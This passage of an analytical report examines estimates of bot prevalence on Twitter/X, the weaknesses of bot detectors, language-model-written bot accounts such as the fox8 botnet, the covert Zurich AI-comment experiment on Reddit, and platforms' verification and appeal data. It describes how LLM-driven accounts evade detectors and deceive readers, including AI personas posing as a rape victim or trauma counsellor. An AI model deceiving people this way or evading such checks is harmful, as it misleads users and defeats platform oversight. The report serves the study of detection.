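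That August, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, alleged that the company had no accurate count of its spam and bot accounts and little incentive to make a full one. Twitter said his claims were inaccurate. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so no court ruled on either number. Twitter's method was much better than the other for estimating a share of daily users, but its result depended on reviewers whose accuracy nobody outside the company had tested.

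### Ng and Carley's 20%

The most prominent recent estimate comes from Ng and Carley, who ran the detector BotHunter on tweets from 2018 to 2021 about seven events, including elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, two superhero films and the pandemic. On average, 21.9% of the accounts in an event (rounded to 20% in the abstract) scored above 0.70, the threshold for counting an account as a bot. The share reached 43% in tweets about the 2020 US election.

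The average appears to give the pandemic collection no more weight than a film's, although the pandemic collection contains about 209 million of the 215 million users listed (the list has no number for *Captain Marvel*). The abstract also attributes 20% of the "chatter" to bots, but the figure is a share of accounts. The accounts above 0.70 had published an average of 56,779 tweets each, and the others 10,695. If the two groups contributed to these discussions in the same proportion, 20% of the accounts would have written 57% of the posts.

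The main weakness is that 20% is an uncorrected flagged share. Ng and Carley took the 0.70 threshold from an earlier study of theirs that looked for a level at which an account's classification stays stable as more data come in. A stable classification can be consistently wrong. If BotHunter's recall on these accounts was 70%, the correction formula gives very different answers for different false positive rates:

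| False positive rate | Prevalence when BotHunter flags 20% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 9% |
| 20% | 0% |

In support of their estimate, Ng and Carley note that it matches Musk's claim that at least 20% of Twitter users were bots. But he said this while trying to get out of buying the company, and his lawyers later argued for half that figure. Ng and Carley also report that BotHunter flagged about 20% of accounts in data from 2023 to 2025, and conclude that it still recognises bots as they evolve. But a detector that wrongly flagged the same share of people each year would also give a steady figure.

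Ng and Carley advise analysts to treat a bot share above 20% as a sign that an event has attracted bot operators. The 43% share in their US election data may be such a sign, but it may also reflect who posts about elections. They collected these tweets through hashtags and phrases such as #maga2020 and #VoteByMail, which very active partisans use often. Some of these partisans may have been misclassified as bots. When He and colleagues checked accounts in the mask debate, many of those that Botometer had wrongly flagged belonged to people who tweeted a lot.

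Ng and Carley's comparison of bots and humans relies on the same labels. The accounts above 0.70 had fewer followers (1,268 on average, against 4,164) but followed more accounts (1,158, against 817). They used more hashtags and abusive words, and a smaller share stated an identity such as "son" or "conservative" in their profiles (21.4%, against 27.0%). BotHunter relies partly on profile details. If it tends to flag accounts with many tweets and few followers, the flagged group will have those traits whether or not bots run the accounts.

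Differences in wording are less likely to arise in this way, but many are tiny. Flagged accounts averaged 0.71 first-person pronouns per tweet, and the others averaged 0.73. With millions of accounts, even this gap is statistically significant, which shows that the two groups differ but not that one of them consists of bots.

Ng and Carley suggest that regulators could bar bots from using toxic language, after testing the idea in randomised trials. If many of the accounts flagged as bots belong to angry people, the finding behind that proposal may describe those people rather than bots.

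### Which estimates can be true together

Another widely quoted number came from SparkToro, a US market research company, which estimated in May 2022 that 19.42% of active Twitter accounts were fake or spam. Like the others, it has its own definition of what to count and its own denominator, the group of accounts the percentage is taken from.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of which accounts | Method | Date |
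|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues: 9–15% | Bots | Active accounts, from nearly 14 million | Botometer | 2017 |
| Twitter: fewer than 5% | Accounts that break spam or manipulation rules | Daily users | Human review of about 9,000 a quarter | Late 2021 |
| SparkToro: 19.42% | Fake or spam accounts | Public accounts that had tweeted recently | Automated spam signals | May 2022 |
| Musk's team: at least 10% | False or spam accounts | Daily users | Botometer on visible accounts | July 2022 |
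| Ng and Carley: 20% | Accounts above 0.70 | Accounts tweeting about an event, averaged over seven | BotHunter | 2018–2021 |
| Ng and Carley: 43% | Accounts above 0.70 | Accounts tweeting about the US election | BotHunter | 2019–2021 |

Most of these numbers could describe the same platform. Imagine that 1,000 accounts log in on one day, of which 300 tweet or like something and 700 only read. Forty of the 1,000 are automated spam accounts, and 30 of those are among the 300 active ones. Another 30 of the active accounts are harmless bots, such as news feeds and weather bots. Twitter's reviewers would count the 40 spam accounts among all 1,000 and find 4%. Someone who counted every kind of bot among the active accounts would find 60 in 300, or 20%. If 40 of those 60 bots and 53 people posted about an election, bots would make up 43% of the accounts in that conversation.

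Varol and colleagues' range also fits, since it describes a different year and a mixture of busy and quiet accounts. Twitter's figure and Musk's cannot both be right, because they are meant to measure the same kind of account as a share of the same daily users. The other estimates are compatible but may still be inaccurate, and those that rely on Botometer or BotHunter contain the detector's errors.

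Figures from SpaceX, which acquired X along with the AI company xAI in February 2026, are hard to compare with any of these. The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines "supported accounts" as humans, bots or similar accounts that log in to X or its chatbot Grok. The total may include active fake and spam accounts, and "daily posts" may include posts by AI. According to Social Media Today, the filing put X at about 550 million users in March 2026, below the 600 million a month that X had claimed. The glossary counts monthly users of X and Grok together, so some of the 550 million may never open X. Multiplying that total by 5% or 20% would not give the number of bots on X, because both percentages describe other groups of accounts.

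## Accounts that write with large language models

The tweets Ng and Carley studied and the bots used to train Botometer predate ChatGPT, released in late 2022. Operators can now have a language model write every post at almost no cost, so writing is a less useful signal for detectors trained to recognise bots partly by it.

*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2026), an essay that first appeared in 2023, was early to argue that detectors relying on wording or subject matter might struggle, because ChatGPT writes fluent text that fits its context. The evidence at that point came from weaker models. A 2019 study had found that even expert readers had trouble recognising text by GPT-2, and Ferrara presumed that newer models had made the job harder. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* adds that clumsy writing came from the templates and weak text generators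 that operators had at the time, and was never an essential part of automation.

| Clue | What a language model changes |
|---|---|
| The same text from many accounts | Every version can have different wording |
| Clumsy syntax | The text is fluent |
| Replies that miss the point | The reply fits the post it answers |
| Account age and history | Nothing, since the platform keeps the record |
| Timing | Nothing, if a fixed program still decides when to post |
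| Network | Nothing, if the bots still follow and repost one another |
| Shared websites and servers | Nothing |

### A botnet that posted its own refusals

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes how Yang and Menczer found a group of accounts writing with a large language model in 2023. ChatGPT often used the phrase "as an AI language model" when it declined a request, and operators who posted its output without checking it would post the refusals too. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, which does not by itself make them bots.

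Several of the other accounts linked to the same three dubious news sites. Yang and Menczer collected every account that linked to any of these sites, 1,140 in all, and called the group fox8 after one of them. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used selfies copied from other people's pages, and most had been created more than seven years earlier.

Botometer, with a threshold of 2.5 out of 5, caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer say that even experts could not easily have judged the accounts one at a time. The evidence came from what the accounts had in common. The three sites' addresses were registered within two days in February 2023, and all three sites ran from the same server address. Each bot followed about 13 others in the group. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group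 of other users who had tweeted the same phrase.

The refusals also give a skewed picture of what the operator wanted. About 81% of the 1,205 refusal tweets followed a request for harmful content, but ChatGPT rarely refused harmless requests, so those would hardly appear in the sample. The discovery depended on the operator carelessly posting the refusals. Yang and Menczer expected later botnets to stop doing this, and a search for the phrase would not find those botnets.

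### Judging the text alone

Yang and Menczer tried two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's classifier did better. When they averaged its scores over each account's tweets, the best threshold separated the fox8 bots from an equal number of humans with an F1 of 0.84.

Yang and Menczer applied that threshold to 1,986 random accounts that had tweeted in May 2023, and the classifier flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They read the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60 out of 100. If 1% of the random accounts were bots using language models, and the classifier caught every one, only about 20 of the 815 flagged accounts would be such bots.

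Yang and Menczer cite a theoretical result that detection remains possible as long as human and machine writing differ, but requires more text as the difference shrinks. For example, if a phrase appeared in 4% of a model's posts and 2% of people's posts, one post would be almost no evidence. In 2,000 posts, though, the phrase would appear about 80 times if the model wrote them and about 40 times if people did. If a newer model used the phrase in only 3% of its posts, an analyst would need more than three times as many posts to be equally sure. Few accounts post that much, so the analyst would probably have to pool posts from accounts already linked by other evidence.

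Ng and Carley tested BotHunter on tweets about the coronavirus from three small open language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B, which wrote 20 each. The average score was 0.69 ± 0.15, just under their threshold of 0.70. They call this borderline and point out that many other studies use a threshold of 0.50.

The test gives little evidence of how well the detector works. If the ± 0.15 is the standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, the detector would catch about 47% of the tweets with a cutoff of 0.70 and about 90% with a cutoff of 0.50. With only 60 tweets, the true average could also be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.73. The average would need to be compared with scores for human tweets, because people's tweets about the pandemic might average 0.69 too. The models only wrote posts, so the test gives no evidence about accounts with a history and a network.

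### Account history without the text

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* reports how well a detector works without reading posts. The June 2026 study used 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled, 43% of them as bots. One random forest used 24 features of the account, such as its age, its followers and the digits in its name. Another used 12 features of the text, such as the number of links and hashtags.

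| Features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.830 |
| Account history | 0.977 |
| Both | 0.981 |

The study then simulated a bot operator who uses a language model by having a program edit the bots' tweets so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters resembled those in people's tweets. On accounts held back for testing, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, the program replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history detector's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests because none of its features depends on the text.

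These figures probably overstate the advantage of account history. The text detector was weak because it saw only a biography and one tweet from each account. No real language model wrote any of the text. The labelled humans were far from typical. Twitter had verified 46% of them, compared with 1% of the bots, and they had gained an average of 741 followers a day, compared with about nine for the bots. A detector could therefore score well on these accounts largely by recognising famous people. The data date from 2017 and 2018, before X began selling verification.

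Account age is also weaker evidence than the study's result suggests. The bots in the study were about four years old on average and the humans between six and seven, so a detector trained on them would learn that older accounts tend to be human. But most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. The study acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts, and suggests looking for sudden changes in behavior instead. For example, an account that posted about a hobby for six years and then spent six weeks on coordinated political messages would stand out. The study did not test this idea.

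### Whether readers notice

In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, 1,095 participants tried to tell replies written by people from replies written by bots using GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. They were right about only 42% of replies. Each participant saw two discussions with five replies each. Only 54 judged every reply in one discussion correctly, and two did so in both.

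Random guessing would have given 50%. The participants did worse because they mostly assumed that replies came from people, while bots had written 85% of the collection from which the replies were drawn. The result therefore reflects how many bots people expected as well as how well they could recognise one. The human replies came from volunteers acting out personas assigned by researchers, which may have made them sound more like bots. The models date from 2023, and current ones write considerably better.

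### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Unlike survey participants, who know they are looking for bots, the forum's users were not warned that they might be reading AI-written comments.

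Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post in the Reddit experiment, and another model compared them and chose one to publish. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them. The researchers who ran the experiment told the forum's moderators that they had written none of the comments but had reviewed each one for harm, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The accounts posted 1,783 comments in total and received 137 "deltas", which posters award to arguments that change their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit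 users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The researchers reported that no user had suggested that AI might have written the comments. But Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from others without telling the owners (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had not known about the experiment, so the shadow bans probably came from routine checks. The bans may have had nothing to do with the writing, since the researchers had created the accounts for the experiment and new accounts can look suspicious whoever runs them.

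The readers' silence is weaker evidence than a recognition test, because nobody asked them and some may have had doubts without saying so. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that half were between 200 and 256 words long. About 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, and 75% appealed to an outside source such as a law or a research report. People arguing on the same forum cited outside sources less often and disagreed less aggressively. A reader could not have noticed these patterns from one comment, but might have from hundreds by the same account. Jaidka and Ahmed knew from the start which comments were AI-written and did not test whether the patterns could identify others.

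After the experiment became public, Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and its lawyer called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

### Language models as detectors

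Language models can also be used to look for bots. The simplest method is to give a model a written description of an account and ask whether the account is a bot. In *MAG-Bot*, Zhao and Qi (2026) built these descriptions from TwiBot-22, using each account's profile, statistics on its posting and vocabulary, the lists it appeared on and up to 20 recent tweets. The model returned a verdict with a confidence level and its reasons, which an analyst can check more easily than a bare score.

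A single model too readily classified accounts as genuine when they presented a consistent professional identity. Zhao and Qi therefore split the work among several instances of a model. One examines the account's activity, one its writing, and one whether its identity is plausible. A fourth reads only their three reports and decides whether the account is a bot. They compared both methods with XGBoost, a standard program that learns from labelled accounts using a series of decision trees. The last row of the table shows a program that calls every account a bot. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

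| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model | 58% | 60% | 45% |
| MAG-Bot | 70% | 83% | About 60% |
| XGBoost | 73% | 96% | 86% |
| "Bot" every time | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Of the 585 test accounts, 421 were bots, so a program that labeled every account a bot would be 72% accurate, which is higher than MAG-Bot's accuracy and almost as high as XGBoost's. MAG-Bot finds many more bots than the single model but also wrongly flags more human accounts. On a platform where 15% of accounts were bots, only about one in five of the accounts it flagged would be a bot. It took eight seconds per account, so checking a million accounts would take about three months, although a platform could run many copies at once.

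Some of the improvement may come from imitating the labels. Zhao and Qi illustrate the improvement with an account that seemed to belong to an academic, had posted nine tweets and thanked a colleague by name. The single model classified it as human, while MAG-Bot classified it as a bot, matching the label. But TwiBot-22's labels come partly from older detectors, which might misclassify an academic who rarely posts. Zhao and Qi found that MAG-Bot wrongly flagged more accounts run by institutions and by people with narrow interests.

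Other studies report better results. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2019 to 2024 in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* and reported that detectors using language models gained up to nine points of F1 on TwiBot-22. Much of the difference probably comes from training on labelled accounts, which Zhao and Qi's models did not have. The review also cites work in which up to 29.6% of bots evaded detection with a language model's help.

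### Detectors on accounts that use language models

Those results don't show how well detectors work on accounts whose posts a language model wrote. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested its own detector and eleven earlier ones on two datasets that include such accounts. fox8-23 combines the fox8 botnet with 1,140 human accounts, and BotSim-24 contains 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 human accounts. The table gives the accuracy of five of the detectors.

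| Detector | Main data | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Order of actions | 0.820 | 0.530 |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and links | 0.932 | 0.663 |
| LMBot | A language model trained with network data | 0.897 | 0.485 |
| CACL | Links | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, text and order of actions | 0.985 | 0.975 |

Detectors that flagged every account in BotSim-24 scored 0.50, so LMBot and digital DNA did no better than guessing there. A detector can therefore do well on one set of accounts that use language models and fail on another, as Echeverría and colleagues found with older botnets.

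TRACE-Bot's score depends very little on text. With profile data alone, it scored 0.985 on fox8-23 and 0.990 on BotSim-24, at least as good as the full version. With tweets alone, including scores from two AI-text detectors, it scored only 0.822 and 0.795.

This fits the idea that account details remain useful for detection when the text does not, but the scores may also reflect how the datasets were built. The human accounts in fox8-23 came from collections that researchers had made years before ChatGPT, while the bot accounts came from 2023. Twitter changed the profile data it supplied between those dates, so a detector could learn to tell old records from new ones instead of humans from bots. The simulated bots in BotSim-24 may also have profiles that no real operator would create. The only real bots in either dataset belong to fox8, a single botnet from early 2023, so these scores are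 poor evidence of how well detectors would identify real accounts that use the models of 2026.

### When an agent runs the whole account

ChatGPT wrote the fox8 bots' posts, but it probably did not decide when they posted. Yang and Menczer suspected that one program chose each action at random with fixed probabilities, because the bots posted, replied and reposted in similar proportions, while those proportions varied widely among people. The researchers predicted that bots would become autonomous, with a language model reading other users' posts, making the decisions and using other software.

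An account need not have that regular mixture if an agent decides whom to follow, what to answer and when to stop. Its timing is also a less useful clue. Only 15.3% of the agents that Li examined on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, posted at regular intervals. These agents had no reason to pass as people, so they are not evidence of how well a covert agent could.

An agent still works towards its operator's goal. Suppose a company runs 50 agents to promote one website. Each can have its own personality and post at different hours about different subjects, but all of them eventually have to mention the site. A search for accounts that share unusual links could find them, as it found fox8. If the agents promote a widely held opinion instead, thousands of real people will be making the same point, and outsiders may be unable to tell the agents from the people, though the platform still has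 its registration records.

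## What platforms do with suspected bots

Platforms hold data about accounts that outsiders never see. When someone creates an account, the platform receives an email address or phone number, the network address of the request and usually some details of the device. It can then log every page viewed from the account, including those where the user doesn't post or react. Its app can also record how the user taps and scrolls, or how fast text appears in the reply box.

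If one man runs 300 accounts from 20 phones, the platform could notice 15 accounts on each phone, all opened in the same week, even if each account has its own face, interests and style. Device and sign-up data should help most with the bots that outsiders find hardest to detect, such as scrapers and fake followers that never post.

The signals are not conclusive, though. The man could buy more phones and add random pauses, and a school or mobile network can put thousands of real people behind one network address.

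Platforms say little about what they look for, because operators could use the details to avoid detection. Reddit considers account-level signals and how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). AI companies have evidence that social platforms lack, such as the prompts used to write a post. In June 2026 OpenAI described a group of suspected Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write material against US data centres. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for English output, and used VPNs, which hide a user's location (TechRadar).

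This extra data should make a platform's detectors more accurate than Botometer or BotHunter, but outsiders cannot confirm this. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for the EU, covering April to September 2024, describes staff reviewing a sample by hand to confirm that an automated rule is precise enough before it goes live. X does not give the precision it found. It publishes the number of appeals and how many succeeded as its indicator of error.

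### What each response proves

A platform that suspects an account can do several things short of suspending it. The table runs from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | What it proves | Cost to a person flagged by mistake | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for declared bots | The operator admits to automation | Small | Operators who do not declare their bots |
| Reduced reach | Nothing | Fewer readers, perhaps without knowing why | Scrapers and fake followers, which need no readers |
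| Captcha | Someone or something solved a puzzle | A few seconds, or more for people with poor eyesight | AI models and paid puzzle-solvers |
| Liveness check | A living person was present at that moment | A face scan, and a device that can make one | People who pass the check for a program |
| Identity or personhood check | Who the person is, or that the person is unique | Some privacy | People who lend or sell their credentials |
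| Suspension | Nothing | The account, its posts and its followers | Operators who open new accounts |

Reddit announced new labels for automated accounts in March 2026. Since the end of that month, registered bots have had an "[App]" label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Previously, only the content they posted was labelled. The change helps readers tell whether a reply came from software, but only if the bot is registered, and the Zurich researchers probably would not have registered their accounts that posed as trauma counsellors.

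A badge that appears to vouch for an account can do more harm than a missing label. On X, users, including bot operators, could buy a blue check mark without any meaningful check of their identity. This was one reason the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025.

Reducing an account's reach suits doubtful cases because the platform can easily undo it, but a person who doesn't notice won't appeal. X reports this measure only for abusive, hateful and violent speech, so its figures don't show how the measure affects bots. Across the EU's 27 countries, users complained about reduced reach 16,521 times in those six months, and X reversed its decision in 7,651 cases, or 46%. It reversed 25% of the account suspensions that users complained about. Platforms may be using the milder measure when they are less sure.

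A captcha is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Current AI models can read most captcha images, and some services pay people to solve the puzzles in bulk, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the user is a person.

### A wave at the camera

Liveness detection requires evidence that is harder to fake. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as the techniques a system uses to decide whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor, rather than to something like a photograph. Under the check X added in October 2026, the user of a suspected account must send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead, which Hutchinson suggests could be less intrusive.

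A person can pass each of these checks in a few seconds and then let software run the account for the rest of the year. X objected in July to unsupervised AI, but a person who waves once doesn't have to read anything the account posts afterwards. At 30 seconds each, the man with 300 accounts could pass the checks for all of them in two and a half hours.

X could compare the faces in the selfie videos to stop one person from unlocking 300 accounts, but it would then have to keep biometric data on everyone it had wrongly suspected. Face ID and Touch ID do the matching on the phone, and the app receives only whether the match succeeded. This protects the user's privacy, but the platform can't detect that the same face has unlocked many accounts.

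How much a video selfie check burdens a real person depends on their circumstances. Most people with a recent phone will lose a few seconds. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* describes a similar check against accounts that programs create or use for abuse. It requires a phone or tablet with a camera app, so someone who uses only a library computer could not pass it. A dissident who posts under a false name may prefer losing the account to sending a video of their face.

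Reddit's checks also apply only to accounts that look automated. The checks use Face ID or passkeys, which are credentials stored on a device that its owner unlocks, and Reddit may restrict an account that fails, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit's policies allow people to post text that AI wrote, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers can pass the check without breaking Reddit's rules.

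### Proving identity or personhood

Some checks go further and tie the account to a particular person. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* says the company may turn a selfie video or an ID photo into a set of numbers describing the face, then compare it with the photos on the user's Facebook or Instagram profiles. Meta does this when it suspects a break-in or needs to confirm who owns an account. The same comparison could catch a bot that uses stolen selfies, like those in the fox8 botnet, but it wouldn't work on any account, human or automated, whose profile photos don't show a face.

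According to Slashdot, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that Reddit aims to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Reddit is considering World ID, a scheme run by one of Sam Altman's companies that scans people's faces with a device called an orb. Such schemes, known as proof of personhood, aim to give each person one credential that contains no name.

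If a platform let each credential support only three accounts, the man with 300 accounts would need credentials from 100 people. He might well get them, since people with no other use for a credential can easily rent it out. But he would have to pay for each one, whereas he can wave at a camera for free.

### Why removal totals do not measure success

The best-known response is to suspend accounts and announce how many. In the summer of 2026, X announced that it had suspended 42,000 chatbot accounts, and then about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. It gave no error rate for either group. According to TechRadar, X also gave no evidence linking the farm to China and did not say how many people had seen its posts. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 200,000 accounts were bots, or what share of similar accounts X missed.

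Platforms routinely remove or suspend suspected bots in large numbers. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, or more than 36 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). X's country figures for April to September 2024 add up to 79.9 million automated suspensions for spam and platform manipulation in the EU, where it had an average of 66.7 million logged-in users a month. In Lithuania, it suspended 2.1 million accounts and had about 410,000 logged-in users.

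Regular users cannot have made up most of the suspended accounts. Many of the accounts were probably made in bulk and stopped at sign-up or soon after. An operator who loses one account can open another, and the total includes each one the platform catches. X does not separate new accounts from those that had been active for years.

A platform that stops more bots than another may be doing better or worse. Suppose one platform makes it easy to register, faces a million bots and stops 990,000. Another requires a phone number, faces 20,000 bots and stops 15,000. The first has stopped 66 times as many bots, and a larger share of those it faced, but 10,000 remain there, compared with 5,000 on the other.

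Changes in removals over time are just as ambiguous. Greer (2025), TikTok's director of public policy in Brussels, credits better detection for an increase in removals for fake engagement, including fake accounts, in the first half of 2025. Removals could also have risen because there were more fake accounts.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest these decisions and to publish the results. In the six months, X received 236,825 complaints about account suspensions under all its rules and reversed the suspension in 59,054 cases, or 25%. Those reversals were about 0.07% of the roughly 80 million suspensions it had made.

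Neither percentage is the share of suspensions that were mistakes. The 25% covers only people who complained, and they are more likely than others to have a good case. The 0.07% would be the right figure only if everyone who gave up had been rightly suspended.

X also publishes rates for automated spam suspensions alone, by language. The last column below multiplies the two rates.

| Language | Suspensions appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversed per 10,000 suspensions |
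|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 16.4% | 5 |
| German | 4.5% | 10.9% | 49 |
| French | 7.0% | 10.3% | 72 |
| Spanish | 10.0% | 8.3% | 83 |

These figures are rough because appeal rates for some other rules exceed 100%, so X must be counting repeated appeals or appeals against earlier suspensions. The appeal rate in English may be low because bulk-made accounts are mostly in English, and nobody would appeal their suspensions.

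The number of mistakes depends on how many wrongly suspended people appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. With *w* for the share of suspensions that are mistakes, *a* for the share of their owners who appeal and *s* for the share of those appeals that succeed,

*w* = reversed share / (*a* × *s*)

For French, X reversed 0.72% of suspensions. If half of the wrongly suspended people appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, 1.8% of suspensions were mistakes. If one in ten appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, 14% were mistakes. The share of mistakes could also be below 0.72% if X reinstated some real bots. Nobody outside X can narrow this range from the published figures, because they don't include the share of wrongly suspended people who appealed or the share of those appeals that succeeded.

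If 1% of the 79.9 million suspensions were mistakes, about 800,000 of the suspended accounts would have belonged to people. That number equals 1.2% of X's monthly logged-in users in the EU. Precision would still be 99%, higher than that of any detector in an independent test.

Appeals are also an imperfect check. X's median time to answer a complaint about a suspension was about six minutes in Germany and under an hour in every other EU country except Lithuania, which leaves little time to investigate. Staff suspended 18,812 accounts for spam after users reported them. French speakers appealed 37% of these decisions, but only 0.8% of the appeals succeeded, compared with 10.3% of appeals against automated suspensions. Either staff make far fewer mistakes than the software, or whoever handles the appeal tends to trust a colleague's decision.

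Other platforms reverse decisions more often, but their figures mix accounts with posts and products. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found that the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Some users may never file a complaint. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not meet the Act's requirements, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

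TikTok's high reversal rate is consistent with its claim, reported by Global Dating Insights, that later checks found 97.6% of its automated decisions on content to be correct. At that rate, if TikTok removes a million videos, 24,000 of the removals will be mistakes. If 26,000 people complain, 12,000 of them about mistaken removals, about 46% of the complaints will succeed.

Under the EU's new common reporting format, platforms also publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, according to Maynard. The first such reports were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). These figures are more informative than a removal total, but they come from the companies themselves. Recall is especially doubtful for bots, because a company can count a missed bot only if it later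 finds it.

Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body, although few do. Maynard counts 7,770 such cases decided in the second half of 2025, of which the platforms lost 85.5%. Many of these losses are defaults, so the figure is weaker evidence against the platforms than it seems. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content the centre needs for a review in the vast majority of account suspension cases. If an eligible case arrives without that content, the centre decides for the user, so a well-run bot would win just as a person would.
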